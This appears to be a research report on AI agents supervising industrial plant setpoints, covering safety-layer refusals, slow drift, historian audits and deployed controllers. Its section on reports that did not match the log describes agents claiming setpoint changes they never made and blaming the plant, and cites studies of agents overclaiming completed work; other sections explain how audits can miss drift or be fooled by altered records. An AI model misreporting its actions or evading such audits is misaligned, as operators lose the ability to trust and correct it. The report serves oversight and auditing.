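In each run, the agent had one goal and was permitted to change only one setpoint. In eight runs, it had to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber from below −24 °C to between −24 and −21 °C by changing the supply-air humidity. In the other six, it had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C by changing the supply-air temperature, and any rise between 0.3 and 0.9 °C counted as success.

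Every ten minutes, a script prompted the agent to continue. The run ended when the agent declared it had finished, its time ran out, the safety layer rejected five commands in a row, or a plant safety rule intervened. The script then restored the original setpoint.

The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. In all eight dew-point runs, the 30-minute moving average of the dew point reached the band 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command. The band is 3 °C wide and the sensors can be off by 2 °C, so the true dew point might have been outside the band. A constant sensor error wouldn't affect the size of the change, however.

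Four of the six temperature runs succeeded after 57 to 65 minutes. The other two began on weekdays after other research groups had warmed the chamber above its normal settling temperature. In one, the agent sent no command for three hours, and the other ended after 41 minutes. Neither run shows whether the goal was achievable.

The agents sent 61 commands to the safety layer, which refused 25:

| Reason for refusal | Commands |
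|---|---|
| Chilled-water setpoint, not allowed in that run | 11 |
| Drying-wheel setpoint, not allowed in that run | 3 |
| Fan setpoint, not allowed in that run | 1 |
| Cumulative limit exceeded | 9 |
| Step too large | 1 |

Two more commands named a setpoint that the plant doesn't make available for writing, and they failed before reaching the safety layer.

The refusal rate of 41 percent is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers hadn't told the agents which setpoint they could change or what the limits were. The agents had to find out from the refusals. The 11 attempts to change the chilled water were also reasonable engineering, since the plant's documentation advises adjusting it together with the supply-air temperature. The number of refusals is a poor measure of how far a controller has gone wrong, as it was for the gate on the simulated distillation column.

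The table also shows that no command failed because of the permitted range, the hourly limit, the waiting time or a recent change by a person, so the live runs left these checks largely untested. Because nobody other than the agent wrote to the plant during any run, the study can't show how an agent and an operator would share control.

### How the cumulative limit restricted a legitimate task

In the temperature runs, the supply-air setpoint could be anywhere from 15 to 21 °C, but the cumulative limit was 3 °C. According to Joo and Kim, each degree of supply air eventually warms the chamber by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C. This gives the following figures:

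| Increase in supply-air setpoint | Eventual rise in the chamber | Compared with the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 0.15–0.20 °C | Below the band |
| 2 °C | 0.30–0.40 °C | Just inside the band |
| 3 °C (cumulative limit) | 0.45–0.60 °C | Inside the band, but usually short of 0.6 °C |
| 4 °C | 0.60–0.80 °C | Reaches the requested 0.6 °C |
| 6 °C (whole range) | 0.90–1.20 °C | At or above the top of the band |

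To deliver the requested 0.6 °C, an agent would therefore need to change the supply air temperature by 3 to 4 °C, which is the whole allowance or more. In one run, the agent kept requesting changes after it had used up the allowance, and the script ended the run after five consecutive refusals. The agent was pursuing the goal the researchers had given it, using the setpoint they had allowed it to change.

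The safety layer can't distinguish this from drift. Leakage continually pulls a value back towards its baseline, but a cumulative limit has no effect until the controller reaches it, and then it stops everything. A larger limit would have allowed the task, but also more drift. A temporary approval, like those in the setpoint record, could instead allow 4 °C for one task.

Operators may also have to revise limits after seeing them in use. In the live chiller tests, Luo and colleagues found some limits so tight that both the AI and the conventional controller violated them. The researchers worked with the building-equipment company Trane to correct these limits. Limits are therefore a part of the configuration that can change, and the baseline should include an approved copy.

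The speed of the four successful temperature runs is harder to explain. If the chamber behaved as a simple first-order lag with its three-hour time constant, an immediate increase of 3 °C would warm it by only 0.13 to 0.17 °C in the first hour, yet the measured rise reached 0.3 °C in about that time. Either the chamber responds faster at first than this model predicts, or it was already warming for another reason. The study had no planned runs with an unchanged setpoint, so some of the agents' apparent success may not be due to them.

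### Why the runs could not show slow drift

The live runs lasted hours, and the script restored the original setpoint after each one, so the next agent did not inherit the previous agent's offset. Some of the offset's effect on the chamber's temperature could remain, however. Joo and Kim allowed for this by setting each temperature goal relative to the chamber's average over the previous hour. Luo and colleagues handled a similar carry-over by discarding the first two hours of data after each change of controller.

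Using a script to return the setpoint every evening is good experimental practice, but it removes the conditions for drift. A plant in continuous use has no such script, so the effect of a limit on cumulative change depends on when the count resets.

Suppose an agent raises the supply-air setpoint by 0.5 °C once a week from an approved 16 °C. If the program always measures from the approved 16 °C, it accepts six increases and refuses the seventh, which would take the setpoint past 19 °C. If it starts a new count each day, the daily total never exceeds 0.5 °C, so the setpoint reaches 21 °C after ten weeks, where the range check stops it. The chamber ends up 0.75 to 1 °C warmer.

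A test of slow drift would have to leave the agent in control for weeks, keep its earlier setpoints in place and let it adjust more than one setpoint at a time. An agent adjusting several setpoints could keep each within its limit while their combined effect on the chamber exceeded what the engineers had approved.

### Reports that did not match the log

In at least four of the 14 runs, the agents reported setpoint changes that they had not made. In one temperature run, the agent sent no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes. During that time it reported five setpoint changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. The agent twice saw that the setpoint had not changed, and attributed the discrepancy to the plant.

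Joo and Kim also had two language models check every factual claim the agent made against the evidence available to it in that turn. Between 24 and 68 percent of the claims in a run were unsupported with GLM-5.2, compared with 4 to 19 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of GLM-5.2's unsupported claims were about the plant and came in turns when it had not called a tool, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol read the plant every time.

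In two runs, the researchers put current readings in each of GLM-5.2's prompts and asked again for a tool call if the model answered without one. In these runs, 31 to 38 percent of its claims were unsupported, compared with 47 to 59 percent in similar runs without these measures. This suggests that fresh readings help, but the runs that included them were also shorter.

GPT-5.6 Sol was both one of the agents and one of the two judges, which could have biased the comparison in its favour. The bias is unlikely to be large, because the other judge, Claude Opus 5.5, ranked the runs almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. The two judges agreed less on individual turns.

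The same problem occurs outside this plant. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and checked their reports against the tool records. In 68 percent of runs, the agents did not look at every file. In 80 percent of those runs, they either claimed a full review or didn't mention the files they had skipped.

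On that test, GPT-5.6 Sol missed files in 59 of 100 runs and gave a misleading report in 56 of those 59. GLM-5.3, a newer model in the same series as the Korean plant's main agent, gave a misleading report in 39 of its 60 incomplete runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's better record at the plant may therefore be due more to its regular readings than to a general tendency to report accurately.

Independent checks seem to reduce false claims of completion. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined customer-service agents that claimed to have completed a task when the database showed otherwise. These claims made up 45 to 48 percent of failures in airline and retail tasks, but only 3 percent in telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result. Telecom was the only domain with such a check, however, and it may differ from the others in other ways. Advani also found that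 language models were poor at spotting false claims in conversation transcripts, which is a reason to treat the exact percentages from Joo and Kim's judges with caution. The false setpoint reports depend less on a judge's opinion, because a program can search the log for a matching command.

An auditor can compare three sources for each setpoint: the agent's response, the safety layer's log and the value stored in the historian.

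| Agent's response | Safety layer's log | Stored setpoint | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a change | Accepted command | Changed | The report is accurate |
| Reports a change | No command | Unchanged | The report is false |
| Reports no change | Accepted command | Changed | The agent left out a change |
| Reports no change | No command | Changed | Someone or something else made the change |

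A false report can also affect later control if it stays in the agent's context or someone copies it into the plant's journal. For example, an agent that wrongly recorded a 3 °C increase in the supply air, and then saw no warming, might conclude that the chamber hardly responds to supply air, store this as a lesson and request larger changes next time. Joo and Kim didn't test whether this happens. They conclude that the safety layer's log, not the agent's account, should be the record of what was done.

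### How much a stored lesson changes an agent

Joo and Kim measured the effect of stored text in a separate experiment that replayed four past incidents at the plant. The agents could read the data but could not control the equipment. Four open-weight models, the smallest with 9 billion parameters, had to diagnose each incident, and a language model scored their answers against a list of required findings. A perfect score was about 1, or slightly more on tasks with a bonus.

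For each incident, the researchers supplied the lesson staff had drawn from it in one of three ways: in the plant description in the prompt, as the original journal record in the prompt, or as a record in a journal the agent could search. Everything else stayed the same, including the models' weights. Each combination was run three times, for a total of 144 trials.

| Incident | Lesson in the plant description | Record in the prompt | Record only in the journal |
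|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillation of the drying unit | 0.885 | 0.922 | 0.642 |
| Series of stops at low airflow | 1.019 | 1.023 | 0.856 |
| Drying unit repeatedly stopping itself | 0.495 | 0.571 | 0.291 |
| Setpoint changes from outside | 0.480 | 0.550 | 0.396 |

Removing the lesson from the prompt cut the score from 0.885 to 0.642 on the oscillation task and from 1.019 to 0.856 on the task about stops at low airflow. The agents still avoided the most tempting wrong explanation in every trial of both tasks, but they did worse on details the lesson had supplied. For example, staff had switched the drying unit from automatic to manual to end the oscillation. The agents earned all the points for this remedy with the lesson in the prompt and 41 percent of them without it.

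This is direct evidence that stored text can change how an agent assesses a real plant while its weights stay the same. The agents under test hadn't written the lessons, so it isn't yet evidence of functional self-modification. For the last two incidents in the table, a separate model wrote the lesson from the incident record. Scores rose by 0.20 and 0.08, but the combined estimate was uncertain, and one of the four models did worse with the new lesson.

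The lessons were also drawn from properly investigated incidents, so the experiment doesn't show what a wrong lesson would do. Other research suggests that agents can produce bad lessons by themselves. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs (2026)* reports that agents that keep rewriting their notes can get worse even at the problems the notes came from, because small errors build up with each revision. *More Memory, Worse Agents (2026)* describes a loop in which a faulty rule shapes an agent's actions, and the agent then derives the same rule again from the record of those actions. It proposes keeping the records but not storing the rules derived from them. In a plant, deleting a bad note would not be enough if the agent could derive it again from the historian.

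Joo and Kim's results also help operators decide which text to monitor. For the first two incidents, the agents used the search tool in just 4 of the 24 trials where the lesson was only in the journal. The journal and related documents contain about 1.5 million characters, but most of that text had little effect until someone put it in the prompt. The 45,000-character plant description had much more influence and is short enough for engineers to compare with an approved copy. They could do this whenever staff regenerate the description from the plant's records, since that is when new lessons are added.

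The comparison should cover the order of the sentences as well as their content. In a broader test with nine tasks, the average score fell from 0.777 to 0.685 when the researchers shuffled the description's sentences. Checking that every approved sentence was present would have missed this change, but a hash of the whole text would have caught it.

In the same test, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.737 with the description, higher than the largest model's 0.672 without it. However, the description stated many of the answers outright, so these tasks probably exaggerate how much it would help in ordinary control.

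### Diagnosing setpoint changes from outside

One incident resembles an auditor's search for drift. Someone had changed a series of setpoints without going through the server that hosts the agents, and the agents had to work out what had happened. They could read the stored measurements and the record of control actions.

Their average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.55. Even with a written record of the same incident in the prompt, they earned only a little over half the points. The score combines several findings, so earning half the points doesn't mean they identified the cause in half the trials. Scores on this task varied between batches of trials, so the figures are approximate.

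The plant's layout may explain part of the difficulty. Operators can change setpoints through the server or through the supervisory control software. If the record of control actions covers only the server, a change made through the supervisory software appears in the historian as a new value with no recorded source. Logging the source of each write at the PLC could fill that gap. Without it, the agent has to infer the source from a missing entry, which could mean either that an operator used another screen or that the logging failed.

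## What records from operating plants show

The agents that tried to trace outside setpoint changes at the Korean plant attempted a small historian audit. A human auditor works from the same kind of stored measurements, with the same gaps, but can also ask the engineers which changes they approved. In a plant with an AI supervisor, the auditor adds up the AI's changes, subtracts what load, weather and other known causes can explain, and investigates the rest.

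### How a historian audit works

1. The auditor extracts every setpoint change since the last approved baseline, with its tag, old value, new value and time. Tuning values and alarm limits belong on the list too, if the historian stores them.
2. The auditor matches each change to a writer and an approval. Any change without both needs an explanation straight away.
3. For each tag, the auditor adds up the changes, counting rises as positive and falls as negative. The sum should equal the current value minus the approved one. If it doesn't, the historian has missed a change.
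4. The auditor compares each sum with the declared causes, which are the conditions that engineers named in advance as good reasons to move that setpoint.

The 35-day check in the grid rules compares a system only with its latest baseline, so a system can pass regardless of the sum in the third step.

The fourth step needs a rule for how far each cause should move the setpoint. A simple one is

expected movement = a × (change in load) + b × (change in outdoor temperature)

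The auditor can estimate a and b from the years when operators chose the setpoints or from later months when engineers reviewed every change.

### A rise of 2.4 °C

Suppose an AI supervisor chooses the temperature of the hot water that a boiler house sends to a factory. Over six months, the target rises from 70.0 to 72.4 °C, and the command log has an entry for every step. Load rises over the same period from 50 to 80 percent of capacity, while the weather stays about the same. In earlier years, operators raised the target by 0.05 °C for each percentage point of load, so load explains 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 °C. That leaves

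2.4 − 1.5 = 0.9 °C

To judge whether 0.9 °C is large, the auditor checks how closely the operators' own setpoints followed the rule. If the standard deviation of their errors was 0.2 °C, the remainder is 4.5 times as large. If errors were normally distributed, a gap of that size would occur by chance about once in 150,000 comparisons. Plant data have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so such gaps occur more often than that, but this one is still large enough to investigate. A remainder of 0.3 °C would not be, because in a plant with 100 tags, about 13 would show a gap at least that large by chance.

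The rule may be slightly wrong. If the estimate of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.01, the load effect is uncertain by 30 × 0.01 = 0.3 °C. Combining this with the usual error gives √(0.2² + 0.3²), or about 0.36 °C, and the remainder is only 2.5 times that. This uncertainty grows as the load moves further from the conditions the operators knew, which weakens the evidence.

The choice of data can also reduce the remainder to zero. Suppose the auditor estimates the load effect from the AI's own six months. The target rose by 2.4 °C while load rose by 30 points, so the estimate is 0.08 °C per point, and load appears to account for the entire rise. The AI's habit is now part of the rule, just as it would become part of a rolling reference.

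An auditor can avoid the formula by comparing hours with similar conditions. To measure energy savings in their live chiller tests, Luo and colleagues grouped the hours by outdoor temperature and building load, compared the AI with the conventional controller within each group, and weighted the results by the time spent in each. The same method would work for setpoints if every group contained enough hours from before and after the AI took over.

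### What the remainder can mean

The chiller plants also provide several innocent explanations for changes that load and weather don't explain. Minerals, dirt and corrosion reduce a chiller's performance over months or years, and cleaning restores it at once. Temperature sensors drift out of calibration, and their readings jump when someone recalibrates them. Luo and colleagues' controller learned to compensate for some miscalibrated sensors, which was a useful adaptation. The software that turned the AI's choices into equipment commands also changed several times during the tests. An auditor would need the maintenance, calibration and software records to check these explanations.

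An AI's changes can also be hard to explain when it acts on forecasts. In Google's podcast *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi*, Pellerzi, a Google engineer, describes watching the AI turn down a chiller for no obvious reason. It was responding to the weather expected two hours later. An auditor who checked only the weather at the time of the change would not find the cause, so a plant should store the forecasts its AI receives.

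The 0.9 °C remainder is therefore worth investigating but, like the reactor's climb to 84 °C, it proves nothing about intent. A remainder of zero wouldn't prove that the AI was behaving properly either. If an undeclared cause called for a target 0.9 °C lower and the AI left the target unchanged, the remainder would be zero.

### How historians thin the data

The reactor example assumed that the historian stored every reading, but many historians don't. The PI System, a historian made by AVEVA, normally applies two filters before it archives a value. *Statistical evaluation data exception and compression algorithm applied industrial data* credits Bristol with naming the second one "swinging door trending" in 1987.

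The first filter, exception reporting, runs in the software that collects data from the plant. According to AVEVA's *ExcMax ExcMin and ExcDev (exception processing)*, the software sends a new value only if it differs by a set amount from the last one sent. A separate setting limits how long the software may go without sending anything. When a value passes the filter, the software also sends the reading just before it, so a sudden jump doesn't look like a gradual slope.

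The second filter, compression, selects which of those values enter the permanent archive. For a measured temperature, the swinging-door method keeps only the points needed to redraw the trend with straight lines, within a tolerance. If engineers have marked a tag as one that changes in steps, as they might for a setpoint, the historian stores a value only if it differs from the last stored value by more than the tolerance.

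A column in an industry magazine, Control Global's *When real time data that isn't real*, complains that engineers still accept a tolerance of 1 percent out of habit, from the days when storage was expensive. If that means 1 percent of a range from 0 to 200 °C, the tolerance is 2 °C. The reactor's climb would then look like this, leaving aside any time limit that forces a value into the archive:

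| Actual setpoint | Difference from last stored value | Stored? | Latest value in the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | – | Yes | 80 °C |
| 81 °C | 1 °C | No | 80 °C |
| 82 °C | 2 °C | No | 80 °C |
| 83 °C | 3 °C | Yes | 83 °C |
| 84 °C | 1 °C | No | 83 °C |

Four steps of 1 °C now appear as a single step of 3 °C. The auditor would calculate a net rise of 3 °C instead of the actual 4 °C, and might wrongly accuse the AI of breaking its limit of 1 °C per step. The auditor would also focus the search for causes on the week of the third step and miss the conditions during the other three.

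Slow drift can't stay hidden indefinitely, though. Both filters compare each new value with the last one they passed on, and that reference doesn't change until another value passes. The archive can therefore lag the real setpoint by at most the two tolerances combined. A reference based on a seven-day average would keep moving with the drift.

Compression causes a different problem for measured quantities. Bregenzer (2023), in a set of AVEVA slides titled *Exception Compression and their Impacts On PI System Performance*, says the purpose of compression is to remove noise while keeping significant changes. But a CUSUM test requires an estimate of the noise, and an estimate from compressed data will probably be too low. Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004), in *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, examined how compression affects statistical monitoring and fault detection.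 They also developed an automated way to tell whether stored data have been compressed in this way, which would be a sensible check before an audit. Two decades later, Faqehi, Alhuraib and colleagues at Saudi Aramco (2025), in *The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems*, studied how compression affects the accuracy of analytical tools.

Storing every setpoint change takes little space, because setpoints change far less often than measurements. In the PI System, engineers can switch compression off for a tag, and any value with an annotation skips compression even when it is on. A program that annotated each of the AI's writes with an approval number would therefore record the authority for the change and keep the change in the archive. Engineers would also have to set the tolerance of the first filter to zero, or the value might never reach the historian.

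### Why an audit needs independent measurements

A historian that stores every value still depends on what the controllers report. The best-known case of false reports is Stuxnet, a malicious program that targeted industrial controllers. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), an analysis for the security company Symantec, concludes that Stuxnet's final goal was to change the code on PLCs and hide the changes from the equipment's operators.

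Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, explains how the concealment worked in one version. The malicious code placed itself between the PLC's electrical connections and its legitimate program. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during the attack, so the control room's screens displayed normal operation. A historian that got its data from the same controller would have stored the replay, so an audit of it would have found nothing wrong.

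Real sensor noise never repeats exactly, so an auditor with the raw readings could check for a replay by looking for repeated noise. In a thinned archive, however, the filters might already have removed the small fluctuations that would reveal the repetition.

A measurement that doesn't pass through the controller is more reliable. For the reactor, this could be a second thermometer with its own recorder, a meter on the steam supply or a laboratory test of the product. If the historian records a steady 80 °C but the steam meter shows consumption rising with no change in feed, at least one of the records is wrong.

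Luo and colleagues found faulty sensors by comparing two water temperatures in a chiller plant. When only one chiller runs, the water leaving it should be about as warm as the water in the shared pipe downstream. They plotted one temperature against the other and found both gradual drift and a jump after recalibration. This method can catch a bad sensor, but if both readings reach the archive through the building management system, it can't detect that the system has been compromised.

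An AI supervisor that may only change setpoints can't do what Stuxnet did. The comparison becomes relevant if the AI can also edit control logic, rescale sensor readings or write to the historian, because it could then alter the evidence used to audit it, deliberately or by mistake. The false reports of setpoint changes at the Korean plant showed that an AI's account of events can't replace measurements.

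### Google's data-centre cooling

Records from working AI controllers would be the best evidence of whether drift happens in practice, but companies mostly publish summaries. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that evidence from deployed cooling systems has lagged behind the development of algorithms.

Google's data centre cooling system is the best-known example. At first it only recommended actions, which people carried out, with energy savings of around 40 percent in the cooling systems, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the later version, which acts by itself. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different actions would affect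 energy use, and discards low-confidence actions and those that would break the operators' limits. If it violates a limit anyway, control passes automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also return to the conventional rules at any time, and the transition is gradual to avoid sudden changes.

Over nine months, the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12 to about 30 percent. Google measured this itself, against the data centres' performance before the AI took control. Because that baseline is fixed, a gradual decline in efficiency would at least show up in the figure. Gamble and Gao attribute the gain to an increase in training data from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million.

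In three-month tests by Luo and colleagues, savings averaged 9 percent at one site and 13 percent at the other, and performance improved as the tests went on. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from learning, software fixes or cooler weather. Weather alone can have a large effect. If a controller saves 5 percent in hot hours and 15 percent in cool ones, its average saving rises from 7 to 13 percent when the share of cool hours rises from 20 to 80 percent, even though the controller hasn't changed.

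Google's figure is a trailing twelve-month average, which should even out seasonal differences. But if the average still included months from before the launch, some of the rise would come from months of AI control replacing them.

Gamble and Gao write that Google had also deliberately kept the AI within a narrow operating range and planned to widen it as the technology matured. This would be an approved change, but an auditor comparing 2018 with a later year would need both sets of limits to tell whether a new behaviour had only become possible under the wider range. The AI had already surprised operators by making colder water than usual in winter. Cold weather is a good explanation, provided someone has listed it as a declared cause.

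More recent information is limited. In the podcast, recorded in early 2025, Pellerzi said that Google had been using AI to run its cooling plants for several years. He recalled savings of 15 to 40 percent but added that he wasn't the expert. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, a web page from 2026, gives the average power usage effectiveness of all its data centres in 2025 as 1.09, which means they used 9 percent more energy than their computers alone. The page doesn't mention AI control of cooling, and a company-wide average couldn't isolate its effect.

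It is also unclear what kind of learning the system uses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not classify the system as reinforcement learning without a public primary source confirming it. But Luo and colleagues, several of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, describe their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the system.

### Yokogawa's controller at Yokkaichi

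The longest detailed record of a learned controller in a chemical plant comes from an ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. A reinforcement-learning system from Yokogawa runs a distillation column there that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The system sets two valves directly instead of giving a target to a conventional control loop, so it has more direct control than the supervisory systems in the earlier examples. Operators used to adjust the valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

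Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article, covers a talk by an ENEOS Materials manager at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference. Engineers first trained the AI on a simulator built from plant data. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted. The AI then ran a column at the plant alone for 35 days in January and February 2022. Operators never took over manually, and all the product met its specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the AI after almost a year of tests. By the time of the talk, the AI had been running for more than four years.

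Fixed rules limit what the AI can do, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (automatic protective shut-offs) remain active. Plant staff in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* say the model works within 5 percent of the target liquid level, and they would like to reduce this margin to 2 percent. Operators can stop the AI and return to the normal control system at any time.

During the first 35 days, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never considered. Staff say they are now comfortable with it. Their confidence may well be justified after years of stable operation, but it also makes them less likely to phone someone about an odd valve movement in the fifth year than they were in the first month.

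The companies report using 40 percent less steam than under manual control. They measured this themselves, and the same figure appears in the accounts from 2023 and 2026. Without results for each year, outsiders can't tell whether the controller's performance has stayed level or fluctuated.

The accounts also differ on which model was running. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that "the same AI control model could remain in use" after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. The company's later customer story reports that a new, more stable version started running in April 2022, after the scheduled shutdown that followed the 35-day test. Both could be true if the announcement refers to a different shutdown, or to later use of the new version. An auditor would need to establish which model was running first, because a change in valve behaviour in spring 2022 could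 come from new weights, from the modified plant or from neither. With a dated list of model versions, stored with the golden baseline, the auditor could check this quickly.

### Other controllers in use

ENEOS Corporation and the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks use AI to run a second butadiene unit, at a refinery in Kawasaki. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023) reports that continuous operation began in January 2023 and claims that the system is more economical and efficient than manual control. Like the figures for Yokkaichi, this comparison is the companies' own assessment.

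*From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a system that controls the chilled-water valves of working air-conditioning equipment. Drift is a more immediate concern in this system because it keeps learning while it operates. Every five minutes, one component forecasts future conditions in each space, a reinforcement-learning agent sets the valves, and a "counterfactual baseline" estimates whether the agent's action helped. Few designs include such a check. But the baseline also learns, and if it learned mainly from periods when the agent was in control, it would have the same weakness as an anomaly detector retrained on recent data.

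Luo and colleagues also tried training their prediction model only on the AI's data, although they had about ten times as much from the conventional controller. The conventional controller's decisions varied so little that the model couldn't learn from them what some actions did, such as running more water pumps. Training only on the AI's data helps a model learn the effect of each action, and leaves the conventional controller's data as an independent record that people can use to check the AI.

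The next table compares the three systems with the most published detail.

| | Google data centres | Yokkaichi column | Chiller tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published duration | Nine months of results; still in use in 2025 | More than four years | Three months per site |
| Limits | Operators' constraints, checked twice | Fixed rules, alarms and interlocks | 59 limits on actions, 24 on measurements |
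| Fallback | Conventional rules | Normal control system | Conventional controller |
| Reported result | Improvement rose from 12% to about 30% | 40% less steam | 9% and 13% less energy |
| Compared with | Performance before AI control | Manual control | Conventional controller on alternate days |
| Who measured | Google | ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa | DeepMind, Google and Trane |

All three results are about efficiency. None shows the net change in each setpoint or valve position since an approved baseline, which would reveal drift.

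### Why no reported drift is weak evidence

None of these accounts describes a controller that slowly moved a plant away from what its engineers had approved. The Yokkaichi manager's claim of four years "without model-related problems" is the most direct statement on the subject. It probably rules out dramatic failures, which people at the plant would have noticed. It is weaker evidence against a change like the reactor's, where quality stays good, no alarm sounds and nobody at the plant would consider it a problem.

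A case of drift becomes public only if the plant's data historian has kept a record of the small changes, someone at the plant runs an audit that adds them up, and the company publishes an embarrassing result about a product it sells or uses. Each of these is uncertain, so the chance of all three may be low.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a particular plant has had unsanctioned drift. If such drift had only a 5 percent chance of becoming public, then after hearing nothing the outsider's estimate should be

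(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 19 percent

The absence of reports barely lowers the estimated chance of drift. If regular audits and a duty to publish raised the chance of disclosure to 80 percent, the same absence would lower the estimate from 20 percent to about 5 percent. These numbers are invented, and the real chance of drift may be far below 20 percent, but the absence of reports can't establish that while so few operators have a reason to look.
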